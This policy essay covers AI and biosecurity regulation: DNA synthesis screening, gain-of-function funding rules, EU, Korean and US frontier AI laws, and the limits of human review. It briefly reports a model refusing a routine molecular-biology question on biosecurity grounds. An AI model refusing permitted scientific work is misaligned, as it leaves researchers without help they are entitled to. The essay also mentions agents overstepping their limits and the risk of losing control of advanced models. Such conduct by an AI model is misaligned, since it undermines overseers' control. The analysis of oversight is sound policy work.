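AI companies mostly propose slower development. TechRadar reports that OpenAI has described gradually raising the limits on AI's intelligence as safety methods improve. It also notes that AI companies' valuations depend on continued breakthroughs. Common Dreams reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and announced a halt to the development of the company's most advanced models because humans could lose control of them.

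Miotti objects that slowing down "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat". This is too strong, because extra time could help if researchers used it to learn how to control more capable systems. But a voluntary halt lasts only as long as the company wants it to, and Anthropic had already dropped an earlier pledge to pause.

### Who checks the state?

Human control of AI isn't necessarily democratic, since a dictator whose police use AI to find protesters also controls it. Just Security describes how authoritarian governments can use "sovereign" AI for censorship and surveillance. It cites an experiment in which the chatbot of the Chinese company DeepSeek had more information about labour organising in China than rival American chatbots did, but suppressed it more aggressively.

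The UK draft's bans apply to the Crown, meaning the government, so ministers couldn't forbid companies to build superintelligence and then build it in a military laboratory. A ban with a military exemption could leave the most dangerous technology with the institution that already has the most power. The Sanders–Casar summary covers any "person or entity" but doesn't specify whether that includes federal agencies.

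The enforcement powers have weaker limits. The Home Secretary could suspend a company's work if they reasonably believed that it was likely to break the law and that continuing would create a material risk. The suspension notice would have to give reasons and a duration, but the draft sets no maximum. Orders under a separate emergency power could apply even if the company had done nothing illegal. They could last six months, and ministers could renew them after giving Parliament their reasons. The draft creates no special right of appeal, so a company would probably have to rely on judicial review.

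A company might also struggle to contest the evidence. Inspectors could test a model in private and forbid the company to keep the detailed results. This would stop companies from training models to pass the test, but a company that believed the inspectors were wrong would have little evidence to show a judge. A court could examine the test in a closed hearing without revealing it to the company's engineers.

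The Commons committee would divide responsibility differently. Ministers answerable to Parliament would decide how much risk society should accept, the AI Security Institute would supply the evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the limits. The committee also thinks companies, the public and Parliament should know who sets the limits and how to challenge them. Sobel's bill could adopt the same division, add a right of appeal and limit how long suspension notices last, without weakening the ban.

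## How do governments guard against irreversible harm from the life sciences?

Biologists and governments have halted whole lines of research since the 1970s, long before anyone proposed a ban on superintelligence. They were cautious because living things reproduce. Nobody can recall a virus that is spreading from person to person the way a manufacturer can recall a faulty insulin pump. If each infected person infects two others, one case leads to about a thousand new cases in the tenth round of infection and about a million in the twentieth.

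The damage is easier to limit when an organism doesn't spread between people. According to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*, the anthrax letters sent in the United States in 2001 caused 22 infections and five deaths, and decontaminating postal buildings cost more than $200 million. Those figures are below the casualty and damage thresholds in the state laws on frontier AI. A contagious agent released in the same way could have kept infecting people after the last letter arrived.

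If a doctor edits an embryo's DNA, the person who develops from it may pass the change on to their descendants. A mistake could then harm generations of people who had no say in the decision.

Governments can refuse to pay for a dangerous experiment, check who buys the DNA for it, or stop a whole line of work.

### Funding review and pauses

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new property or strengthens an existing one. Much of it is harmless, such as engineering bacteria to make insulin. The disputed experiments make pathogens more dangerous, often to learn how they might evolve naturally. The US government paused funding for some of this work on influenza, SARS and MERS from 2014 to 2017, then began reviewing such research case by case.

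President Trump ordered a broader halt on 5 May 2025 in Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, in which he accused the previous administration of insufficient oversight. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, a new oversight policy was due to take effect the next day, and universities had already prepared for it. The order gave officials 120 days to revise or replace that policy, but they took more than 14 months.

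The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) replaces earlier rules. It bans federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the consequences for society could be seriously harmful. These outcomes include making a pathogen spread more easily and recreating an extinct one. The policy covers all biological agents, whereas earlier rules relied more on lists of agents.

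Research that only might lead to one of the seven outcomes can still receive funding after a review. Suppose a university researcher wants to study how a flu virus becomes resistant to a drug.

1. She states in writing whether the project meets, or could meet, the definition of dangerous research.
2. If it could, she and a university committee with at least five experts weigh its risks and benefits.
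3. If a federal agency is considering the project, they write a full assessment and a plan to change the experiment so that it doesn't produce a banned outcome.
4. A national review body makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days, and the agency decides.
5. If the funded work may have become dangerous research after all, she must stop immediately and tell the agency within 24 hours.

A violation can cost the researcher or the university its current federal funding and up to five years of eligibility for life-science grants.

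The first step depends on the researcher's judgement, though the funding agency must check her statement. Each year, the review body may also audit a random sample of up to 25% of the statements that projects raise no concern. The funding agencies set up this body, and government officials can be members, although it is called "independent".

Scientists disagree about whether the broad wording is an advantage. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson (2026) welcomes review of the grey areas because no list can anticipate everything biologists will do. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter rules, fears that the policy could prove too lax or too strict, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). His concern is understandable because a project counts as potentially dangerous if experts would expect a banned outcome with a "non-trivial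 likelihood", but the policy gives no figure. Two committees could therefore treat the same 2% chance differently.

The policy applies to researchers only as a condition of federal funding. A university that receives such funding must also look for dangerous research paid for by others and report it every year. A company with no federal funding is "strongly encouraged" to set up equivalent oversight. According to the policy, stopping all such research would require new legislation.

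In December 2026 the government was still putting the system in place. The review body was due by 18 October and the agencies' guidance by 17 November, but universities have until 16 January 2027 to form their committees. The 2025 suspension continues until the guidance and the review body both exist.

### How a supplier screens a DNA order

Researchers who need a gene often send its sequence to a company that makes the DNA, which gives the company a chance to stop a dangerous order. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces screening to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus chemically. Companies then voluntarily developed screening software. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy encouraged wider use in its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024).

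The US government replaced that framework on 5 November 2026. Under the new policy, recipients of federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, describes the requirements in NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*. An order from a university would go through roughly these steps:

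1. The supplier verifies who the customer is.
2. Software compares the order with a list of sequences linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains the list and must have verified the software. Every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the units of DNA, has to go through this check.
3. If the software finds nothing and the customer is legitimate, the supplier makes the DNA.
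4. If the software finds a match or a near-match, a human expert decides whether it is a real concern or a false alarm.
5. If the concern is real, the expert finds out who will use the DNA and whether they are allowed to have it.
6. The supplier fills or refuses the order and reports any concern it can't resolve. The screening service reports flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI.
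7. The supplier keeps its records for at least eight years.

The expert reviews flagged orders but normally never sees the others, so if the software misses a dangerous sequence, the expert cannot correct the mistake. The software also has to avoid too many false alarms, because experts who clear hundreds of harmless orders may start to approve them too quickly. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the 2024 framework had suppliers check 200 nucleotides at a time. Checking shorter stretches can reveal more but also tends to produce more accidental matches.

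Expert review is expensive too. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University told the radio station KBIA that genes keep getting cheaper while the cost of screening stays roughly fixed. Suppose a supplier receives 100,000 orders a month, its software flags 1% of them, and each flagged order takes an expert half an hour at $100 an hour. Review then costs $50,000 a month, or 50 cents per order, which is 0.5% of a $100 order but 5% of a $10 one. A company that skips the reviews can charge less, so careful suppliers have good reason to want the same rules for everyone.

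AI protein design has exposed weaknesses in screening software. Hindustan Times reports that companies wrote and distributed fixes before researchers published the weaknesses in October 2025. The researchers tested the software on computers and did not show that the redesigned proteins would be dangerous. Suppliers will need further updates as design tools improve. Under the new US policy, NIST will test both the software and the suppliers by trying to get past them, which should reveal more than a supplier's own assurance.

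The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA inside the customer's laboratory. New machines must refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Machines already in laboratories are exempt. 王方 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports that manufacturers are encouraged, but not required, to replace them or buy them back. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomes the policy but finds some of its terms vague and worries about customers who split purchases among several suppliers.

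The largest gap is that private customers don't have to use certified suppliers. Many companies may screen everyone anyway, since running two systems is inconvenient, but a company that sells only to private customers has little incentive to screen. NIST's new work is also "subject to the availability of funding", and the requirements won't all apply until October 2027.

### Binding rules for suppliers

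Two bills in Congress would extend screening beyond federally funded buyers. S. 3741, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026, would make the Secretary of Commerce require suppliers to screen orders and customers, according to the National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197* (2026) lists the second, a House bill introduced in August and sent to the Energy and Commerce Committee. Neither had become law by December, and both expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

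Supporters of the bills include DNA manufacturers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, who together signed an open letter for mandatory screening in June, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Both groups have an interest in the outcome. Manufacturers that already screen would face less low-cost competition, and AI companies would benefit if another industry stopped an attack that their own safeguards had missed. The proposal may still be good, because a supplier can stop a dangerous order whether or not the customer used AI.

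The UK government's voluntary 2024 guidance asks suppliers of synthetic nucleic acids to screen orders and customers. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening a legal duty for suppliers in the EU, but it has not been adopted. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that access to the American market could spread screening without a treaty. A German company that wanted to sell to American universities would have to meet the US standard, and might then find it easiest to screen its European customers too.

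### Stopping a whole line of work

In 1974 a group of scientists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They had no legal power to stop anyone. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with safety rules that matched containment to the estimated risk of each experiment. The most dangerous experiments remained off limits. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines the next year and made them a condition of its funding.

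Asilomar worked partly because few laboratories could do the experiments and the pause lasted only months. Scientists could also learn more about the risks from safer experiments, which later allowed NIH to relax the rules. But the people who wanted to do the research largely decided how to restrict it, and the public had little say.

Mirror life is a more recent case. Most molecules in living cells have a fixed "handedness", like a left or right glove, and a mirror bacterium would be made of molecules with the opposite handedness. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had worked towards creating mirror cells, warned that such a bacterium might escape immune defences and natural predators. They asked colleagues not to make one unless new evidence showed it would be safe, and asked funders not to pay for the work.

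Nobody can build a mirror bacterium yet, and the scientists thought it would take at least a decade. A moratorium would disrupt relatively little, since no patient depends on the organism and no company sells it. The July 2026 US policy bans federal funding for creating mirror organisms, but only in a footnote. 虎嗅网 reports that no government had formally prohibited such research by law, and that scientists disagree about the value of a ban at this stage. A ban would need to distinguish mirror organisms from individual mirror molecules, which can't reproduce and may be useful as long-lasting drugs.

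Heritable genome editing has stricter rules because someone has already done it. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited embryos that became twin girls, and a court later sentenced him to three years in prison. Prominent scientists called for a worldwide moratorium in 2019. There is still no worldwide treaty, but many countries, including Britain, prohibit starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. In the United States, Congress has used annual spending laws since 2015 to stop the drug regulator from considering applications for trials, a restriction that lapses if Congress stops renewing it.

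These bans still allow doctors to edit a patient's own blood cells, for example to treat sickle-cell disease, because the patient's children don't inherit the change. Most couples who risk passing on a serious genetic disease can have their embryos tested and choose an unaffected one. Few patients therefore lose a treatment, but those few may have no good alternative. Private money could also weaken the moratorium. In 2025 the American start-up Preventive announced that it had raised about $30 million for research on embryo editing, so withholding public funds would not stop this work.

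| Safeguard | Is it binding? | Who decides? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US pathogen policy | As a condition of federal funding | Funding agency, after outside review | Being set up; 2025 suspension continues |
| US DNA screening policy | As a condition of federal funding | Supplier decides on each order; NIST verifies the software | Phased in until October 2027 |
| US screening bills | Would bind suppliers | Congress, then federal regulators | Not law |
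| UK screening guidance | No | Suppliers and customers | Voluntary |
| EU Biotech Act | Would bind suppliers | EU legislators, then national authorities | Proposal |
| Recombinant DNA rules | As a condition of NIH funding | Scientists at first, then NIH and local committees | Moratorium ended in 1975; guidelines remain |
| Mirror-life moratorium | Voluntary, apart from funding bans | Scientists and funders | No dedicated statute |
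| Limits on heritable editing | By law in many countries | National legislatures | No worldwide treaty |

### Biological AI models

Frontier-AI statutes mostly do not cover specialised biological models, which learn from DNA or protein sequences. President Biden's 2023 order on AI set a separate reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for such models, a thousandth of the general threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

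The July 2026 pathogen policy doesn't fill this gap. Researchers may use federal money to design an organism on a computer, unless the work involves a country or institution of concern. The restrictions begin when they plan to make the organism in a laboratory. A group of federal officials will monitor AI in biology. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) contrasts this monitoring with a ban on funding.

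Some developers restrict the data they use to train their models. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data for its genome model Evo 2. This limits what the published model can do, but anyone with the weights can try to train it further. Filtering out all viruses would also hinder useful research. Researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute used AI to design 16 working viruses that infect only bacteria, and such viruses might one day treat infections that resist antibiotics.

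Developers of general-purpose models mostly rely on thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards. In the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "high" level if it meaningfully helps novices create a known biological threat. It reaches the "critical" level if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one.

Safeguards can also block ordinary science. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) compares several models' responses to a question about a method for removing human DNA from patients' samples before testing. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, but leading open-weight models answered, and an expert rated two of their answers above the answer from the earlier Claude Opus 5. The comparison used one question and one judge, so it doesn't measure how often models refuse, but a refusal offers little protection if an equally good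 answer is available elsewhere.

### The novice trial

A randomised trial by Hong and colleagues, published in February 2026, is the best direct test of whether general-purpose models help novices in a laboratory. They recruited 153 people with minimal experience in biology and gave them tasks that together resembled part of the process of producing a virus. One group could use the internet and AI models from mid-2025, while the other could use only the internet.

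Four of the people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of those without it (6.6%). In Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, Joe Torres, who worked on the trial, says the models often produced answers "that looked plausible but were wrong".

Nine successes are too few to show that AI makes no difference. By a rough calculation, the 95% confidence interval for AI's effect runs from a fall of about 9 percentage points to a rise of about 6. A 6-point rise would nearly double the internet-only group's success rate. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, though no difference was statistically significant. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists within the study period. It can't rule out a smaller benefit, and it didn't test people with more training.

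The trial is even weaker evidence about current models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the participants' conversations with the models and found that wrong advice was common. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. Many people had assumed that novices failed mainly because they lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill gained by working in a laboratory. If bad advice was also a cause, better models might help novices get further even without any gain in manual skill.

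More accurate advice doesn't guarantee success in the laboratory. On a virology test with 322 troubleshooting questions, novices using AI scored 28%, according to Hindustan Times. AI models alone scored 55% to 61%, and leading human experts averaged 22% on the portions they took. The novices evidently failed to use much of the information the models could provide, as in the experiments where people with a tool did worse than the tool alone.

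Models also have trouble choosing what to do next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave agents the records from 20 real laboratory decisions and asked them for the next step. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 met about 41% of the criteria on average. Short hints often improved the results, so the models seem to have had relevant knowledge they didn't apply. But the benchmark covers drug discovery and genomics, and a model can help a novice even if it chooses experiments less well than a professional does.

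A new trial with current models would be much more informative, ideally with enough participants to detect a doubling of the success rate. No such result appears to have been published by December 2026. Until then, developers have reason to keep their biological safeguards and to measure how often those safeguards block legitimate questions.

### The cost to medical research

Funding pauses can delay treatments. According to 虎嗅网, the US government suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis. Some antibody work also stopped. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is usually treatable, so it is an odd main target for a policy against catastrophic outbreaks. Gronvall thinks the new policy is meant to discourage all research on infectious disease.

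Tuberculosis kills about 1.2 million people a year. If the suspended projects would have brought forward by one year a treatment that prevents 1% of those deaths, stopping them would lead to about 12,000 more deaths. If the research could cause an outbreak that killed 10 million people, the suspension would have to reduce the probability of that outbreak by at least 0.12 percentage points (12,000 / 10,000,000) to prevent as many deaths as it caused. A reduction that large seems implausible for most tuberculosis projects, though less so for one that made the bacterium resistant to every available drug. The same calculation could favour a ban on an experiment that made a deadly flu virus spread easily between people.

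Supporters of precaution have a strong argument for a short pause while experts examine an experiment, because a suspended project can restart but an escaped virus may never disappear. The argument weakens as the pause continues, because researchers leave, samples deteriorate, and patients who die during the delay don't benefit when the work resumes. Reviewers should therefore clear low-risk projects quickly instead of leaving all 40 suspended until the whole system is ready.

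The policy allows a faster review, within 30 days, for research critical to national security or needed to respond to a declared health or agricultural emergency. But much useful research has to happen before an emergency. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports concern that limiting carefully regulated work will leave the country less prepared for future outbreaks. Gronvall, who supports DNA screening, also wants more spending on vaccines and hospital readiness. This would help against natural and deliberate outbreaks, including those that no funding rule or DNA supplier could have stopped.

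## How do the two kinds of rule fit together?

The same AI model can fall under both kinds of rule. Its developer may have to test whether it helps people make biological weapons, while an employer using a product built on it has to make sure a recruiter can overrule the product's assessment of a CV. The EU and South Korea each put both duties in one law. In the United States, they come from separate state laws, and Congress is debating whether to override some of them.

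### One model and three companies

Suppose a developer trains a general-purpose model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. A software company rents access to the model and builds a tool that ranks job applicants, and an employer uses the tool to hire 50 people.

Under the EU's AI Act, the developer must document the model. Because the model took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, it must also reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model's weights. The software company is the provider of a high-risk system, so it must test the tool, manage its risks and design it so that people can oversee it. The employer, as the deployer, must assign a competent reviewer, follow the instructions, keep the tool's logs and tell applicants that it uses the tool. The developer's duties began in August 2025, but the other two companies have until December 2027 to comply.

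Article 53 requires the developer to give the software company enough documentation to understand the model's capabilities and limits. The documentation must cover the model's intended tasks and acceptable uses, how to integrate it, and the type and origin of its training data. It doesn't specifically have to include the model's error rate for older job applicants, so the software company has to measure that itself or negotiate for help in the written agreement that Article 25 requires. Both articles protect trade secrets, so the two companies may disagree about how much the developer has to reveal.

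The software company then writes instructions for the employer, covering the tool's accuracy, known limitations and oversight measures. Suppose a recruiter sees a score of 62 for an applicant with a two-year career gap. She can read the CV, disagree with the score and arrange an interview. But she can't see whether the model gives lower scores to everyone with a career gap, or whether the same applicant would have scored 71 before the developer updated the model last week. She can correct one result, and the software company can change the tool's settings, but only the developer can retrain the model.

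Information about faults also has to go back up the supply chain. An employer that has reason to think the tool poses a serious risk must stop using it and inform the software company and the authorities. The Act doesn't clearly require the software company to tell the model's developer, though a contract could. Without one, the developer might never learn that its model was causing the same problem in several competing hiring tools.

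If the employer instead takes on a provider's duties by turning an ordinary chatbot into a ranking tool, the chatbot's original provider must give the employer information and technical access, unless that provider clearly ruled out high-risk uses. An employer that ignores such an exclusion takes on the most demanding duties with the least information about the model.

### South Korea's single law

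South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, imposes a human oversight duty on "high-impact" AI and a safety duty on "high-performance" AI. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* notes that one system can fall under both.

High-impact AI is AI that can seriously affect people's lives, safety or rights in listed fields such as recruitment. According to Cooley's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (2026), companies that operate it must give a "meaningful explanation" of its results, plan how to protect users, provide for human intervention and supervision, and document these measures. However, they only have to make an effort to assess its impact on fundamental rights.

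The safety duty applies to systems trained with at least 10^26 FLOP, a threshold set by the law's enforcement decree. Yoo (2025), in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*, reported that the government would finalise the decree without major changes. IAPP's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* explains that developers of systems above the threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and set up a system for responding to safety incidents. The duty covers the model in the example. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP would be presumed to pose systemic risk in the EU but would have no compute-based safety duty in South Korea.

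South Korea and the EU may also treat the recruiter differently. Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* describes high-impact AI as "fully automated systems" in critical sectors. If the authorities apply the law that way, a hiring tool could stop counting as high-impact once a recruiter is added, and the duty to make the recruiter's oversight work would no longer apply. The European Commission rejected that approach in its draft guidelines.

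South Korea has done little to enforce its AI Act so far. The US International Trade Administration reports that the science ministry is deferring most investigations and fines for at least a year, with exceptions for serious harm such as deaths or human rights violations. The government may extend this period. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* argues that the decree delays the law's consequences and narrows its reach, and quotes official documents that describe the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium". A grace period gives small companies time to learn the rules. But an exception that applies only after serious harm has occurred is a poor fit for the safety duty, which is meant to prevent that harm.

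### The FRONTIER Act

In the United States, California's SB 53 covers the model's developer, while the state's privacy rules may cover the employer. None of the three state frontier laws requires the developer to give the software company the kind of documentation described in Article 53. The software company can read the developer's public transparency report and negotiate for anything else it needs.

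The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would create federal rules for the developer and leave most regulation of the employer to the states. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses California's threshold of 10^26 operations and almost the same definition of catastrophic risk. It has three levels of duties, and companies at the higher levels must also meet the lower ones:

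- Every frontier developer would publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents to the Department of Commerce within 72 hours.
- A large developer would publish a safety framework, follow it and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it had. This level requires more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over three years.
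- A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over three years, would also hire a government-licensed "independent verification organization". This body would report at least every six months on whether the developer's safeguards were good enough.

The licensed verifiers would go further than the Illinois auditors, who don't judge the quality of a company's framework. The verifiers would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test is sensible but hard to apply consistently, since one verifier might value faster drug discovery much more than another. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the developer would still make the first judgement and has a strong incentive to release the model. It also notes that the bill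 gives whistleblowers no way to report violations.

The bill's definition of an incident is broader than California's. Theft of model weights and loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt. The Hugging Face breach would probably have been reportable if the models involved were above the threshold. The bill doesn't define loss of control, so Commerce would have to specify which of the many cases of agents overstepping their limits are reportable.

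Commerce could raise the thresholds for computation, revenue and spending, but not lower them. If more efficient training made smaller models dangerous, only Congress could extend the law to cover them.

### The power to suspend a model

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This power is broader than the one in the AI Kill Switch Act, which covers only systems offered to others. A suspension would normally extend to modified versions of the model and to later models trained substantially on its outputs, so a developer couldn't avoid the order by distilling the model into a smaller one.

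The Secretary could issue a provisional order before completing a full assessment, but it would lapse after 45 days at most. A final order would need written findings and would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with new findings. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and people who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

These time limits are a clear improvement on the AI Kill Switch Act, whose orders have no expiry date. But a developer couldn't challenge a provisional order in court until a final order replaced it, except on constitutional grounds. The developer could ask for a hearing, which the Secretary would have to hold and decide within 30 days. The trigger is also less strict than it sounds, because the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as any foreseeable and material chance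 of the listed harms. A Secretary could therefore argue that a model presented an imminent risk months before anyone was likely to misuse it.

Section 8 of the bill would be the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. In June 2026 the government used export controls against two Anthropic models. Under the bill, it could use export controls for this purpose only by following the Section 8 procedure, which would protect companies from improvised orders.

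### Floor or ceiling

Federal rules can act as a floor, which lets states demand more, or as a ceiling, which stops them from doing so. Congress has argued about this for more than a year. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump then tried to limit state laws without Congress. His Executive Order 14365 of 11 December 2025 directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge those laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

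An executive order can't repeal a state law, as Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center argued within days (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). The Commerce Department also missed its 90-day deadline for listing the onerous laws (MultiState, *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026*, 2026). But the pressure seems to have had some effect. MultiState says the threat to broadband money helped persuade Virginia's legislators to hold back. In Utah, a Republican's frontier-AI bill passed a House committee without opposition, then died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

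In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a national standard, arguing that states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" (quoted in Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*). In June, Obernolte and Trahan published a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act replaced this with a narrower limit on state laws that has no end date. Under it, states could not impose new obligations on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the laws this limit targets.

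States could still regulate employers and other users of AI, protect children, and enforce general laws on discrimination and privacy. The change persuaded the advocacy group Public Knowledge to support the bill. In the hiring example, California would lose much of SB 53 but keep its rules for the employer.

But the ceiling covers more companies than the federal duties do. Its definition of a developer includes anyone who builds or trains an AI model, at any level of computation. A company with a dangerous model trained using just under 10^26 operations would have no federal duties, and no state could require it to disclose how it managed catastrophic risk. The clause on incident reports also mentions any "material failure of a safety mitigation". A court might read that as blocking a state rule requiring developers to report chatbots that give dangerous medical advice. This supports Americans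 for Responsible Innovation's warning that drafting problems could extend the ceiling to patient and consumer safety.

The timing is another problem. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, states would apparently lose these powers that day, but Commerce would have until 28 August to set up incident reporting, and large developers would have until March 2028 to publish their frameworks. Outside verification of very large developers would start later still, because Commerce would first have to license a verifier. Letting each state rule continue until its federal replacement began would avoid the gap.

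On 19 November 2026 Trahan proposed to turn the federal ceiling into a floor, so that more protective state laws would survive. She had not released the full text by the end of the month. A 24-hour deadline for incident reports is clearly more protective than a 72-hour one. But a state law that had a 24-hour deadline and required reports only when someone was injured would be stricter in one respect and weaker in another. The bill would need to specify who compares the laws, and whether they compare whole laws or individual duties.

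Industry wants one set of rules. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association told a panel on 1 December that inconsistent state requirements could be especially costly for small businesses. This is a better argument against conflicting rules on everyday products than against frontier laws, since small businesses rarely train frontier models and the three existing frontier laws are very similar. The association estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but that figure depends on its assumptions about how quickly companies would adopt AI.

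### Prospects after the midterms

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, with at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and a 56–44 majority in the Senate. Even if every Democratic senator supported a bill, it would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. Overriding a Trump veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, including at least 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House.

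The existing bill expires on 3 January 2027. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported on 24 November that Obernolte hoped the House would pass the summer's AI bill before then. He may have meant a broader proposal, because the bill Vedomosti describes would give a federal AI standards centre $100 million a year, which the FRONTIER Act's official summary doesn't mention. Trahan may continue without Obernolte. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that he had not agreed to her changes, which would also add audits and disclosure for AI systems that help build their successors.

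AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that lawmakers still disagreed in early December about overriding state laws. At the panel on 1 December, Butler did not expect a bill to become law within a year, and the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia was not confident of a comprehensive one. The podcast host Rob Wiblin suggests attaching popular measures to bills that a president finds hard to veto, such as the annual defence bill. That might work for incident reporting, but it would be harder for the FRONTIER Act as a whole because the dispute over state laws would come with it.

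### Can review of single decisions prevent a catastrophe?

Reviewing single decisions works best when the decision can wait and a mistake does limited damage. A job application can wait until Monday, and if the recruiter misses one good applicant, her review still helps the others she saved from rejection. An AI agent may take hundreds of actions in that time. Some harm also happens before there is anything to review. Once a thief has copied a model's weights, rejecting the model's next output does not reverse the theft.

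Preventing catastrophic harm also requires a much higher catch rate than hiring does. A hiring reviewer who catches half of the errors may be useful. But suppose people make 40 serious attempts a year to use a model for a mass-casualty attack, and reviewers have a 99% chance of stopping each one. The chance that at least one gets past them in a year is about 33% (1 − 0.99^40). The radiologists and clinicians in the studies of automation bias caught far fewer than 99% of wrong outputs.

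A shared model can also make the same mistake in many places at once. Suppose 200 hospitals use assistants built on one model, and an update makes it misread a blood test. Each hospital gets four wrong recommendations that morning. If doctors catch three-quarters of them, they protect 600 patients, but 200 still get the wrong treatment. Each doctor sees at most a few odd results and has little reason to suspect a national problem. The developer, or an authority that collects reports from all the hospitals, could notice the pattern and withdraw the update.

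A reasonable counterargument is that a complicated attack takes many steps, and each one gives a reviewer another chance to notice. If a reviewer has an independent 30% chance of catching each of ten steps, the chance of catching at least one is 97% (1 − 0.7^10). But if every step looks like ordinary laboratory work, a reviewer who misses the first will probably miss the rest, and the overall chance could stay close to 30%.

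Human review can therefore help prevent a catastrophe if an attacker has to pass through a step that is rare, can be delayed and gives the reviewer enough information. For example, an expert can hold a suspicious DNA order until the customer explains it. The decision to release a model is also suited to review, because a company makes it only a few times a year, can postpone it and can read months of test results first. Oversight at these points is much more useful than asking someone to approve thousands of an agent's routine actions. Technical safeguards are still necessary, because a model can cause harm inside the company before anyone decides to release it.

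### Many small wrongs

Rules on catastrophic harm would do little to help the applicant with a career gap. If one in 1,000 of the 1.1 billion rejections in the Workday case had been a mistake, and each mistake had cost the applicant $2,000 in wages, the total loss would have been $2.2 billion. (The error rate and the wage loss are invented for illustration.) That is more than twice the damage threshold in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, but the losses would not come from a single incident, and lost wages are probably not property damage.

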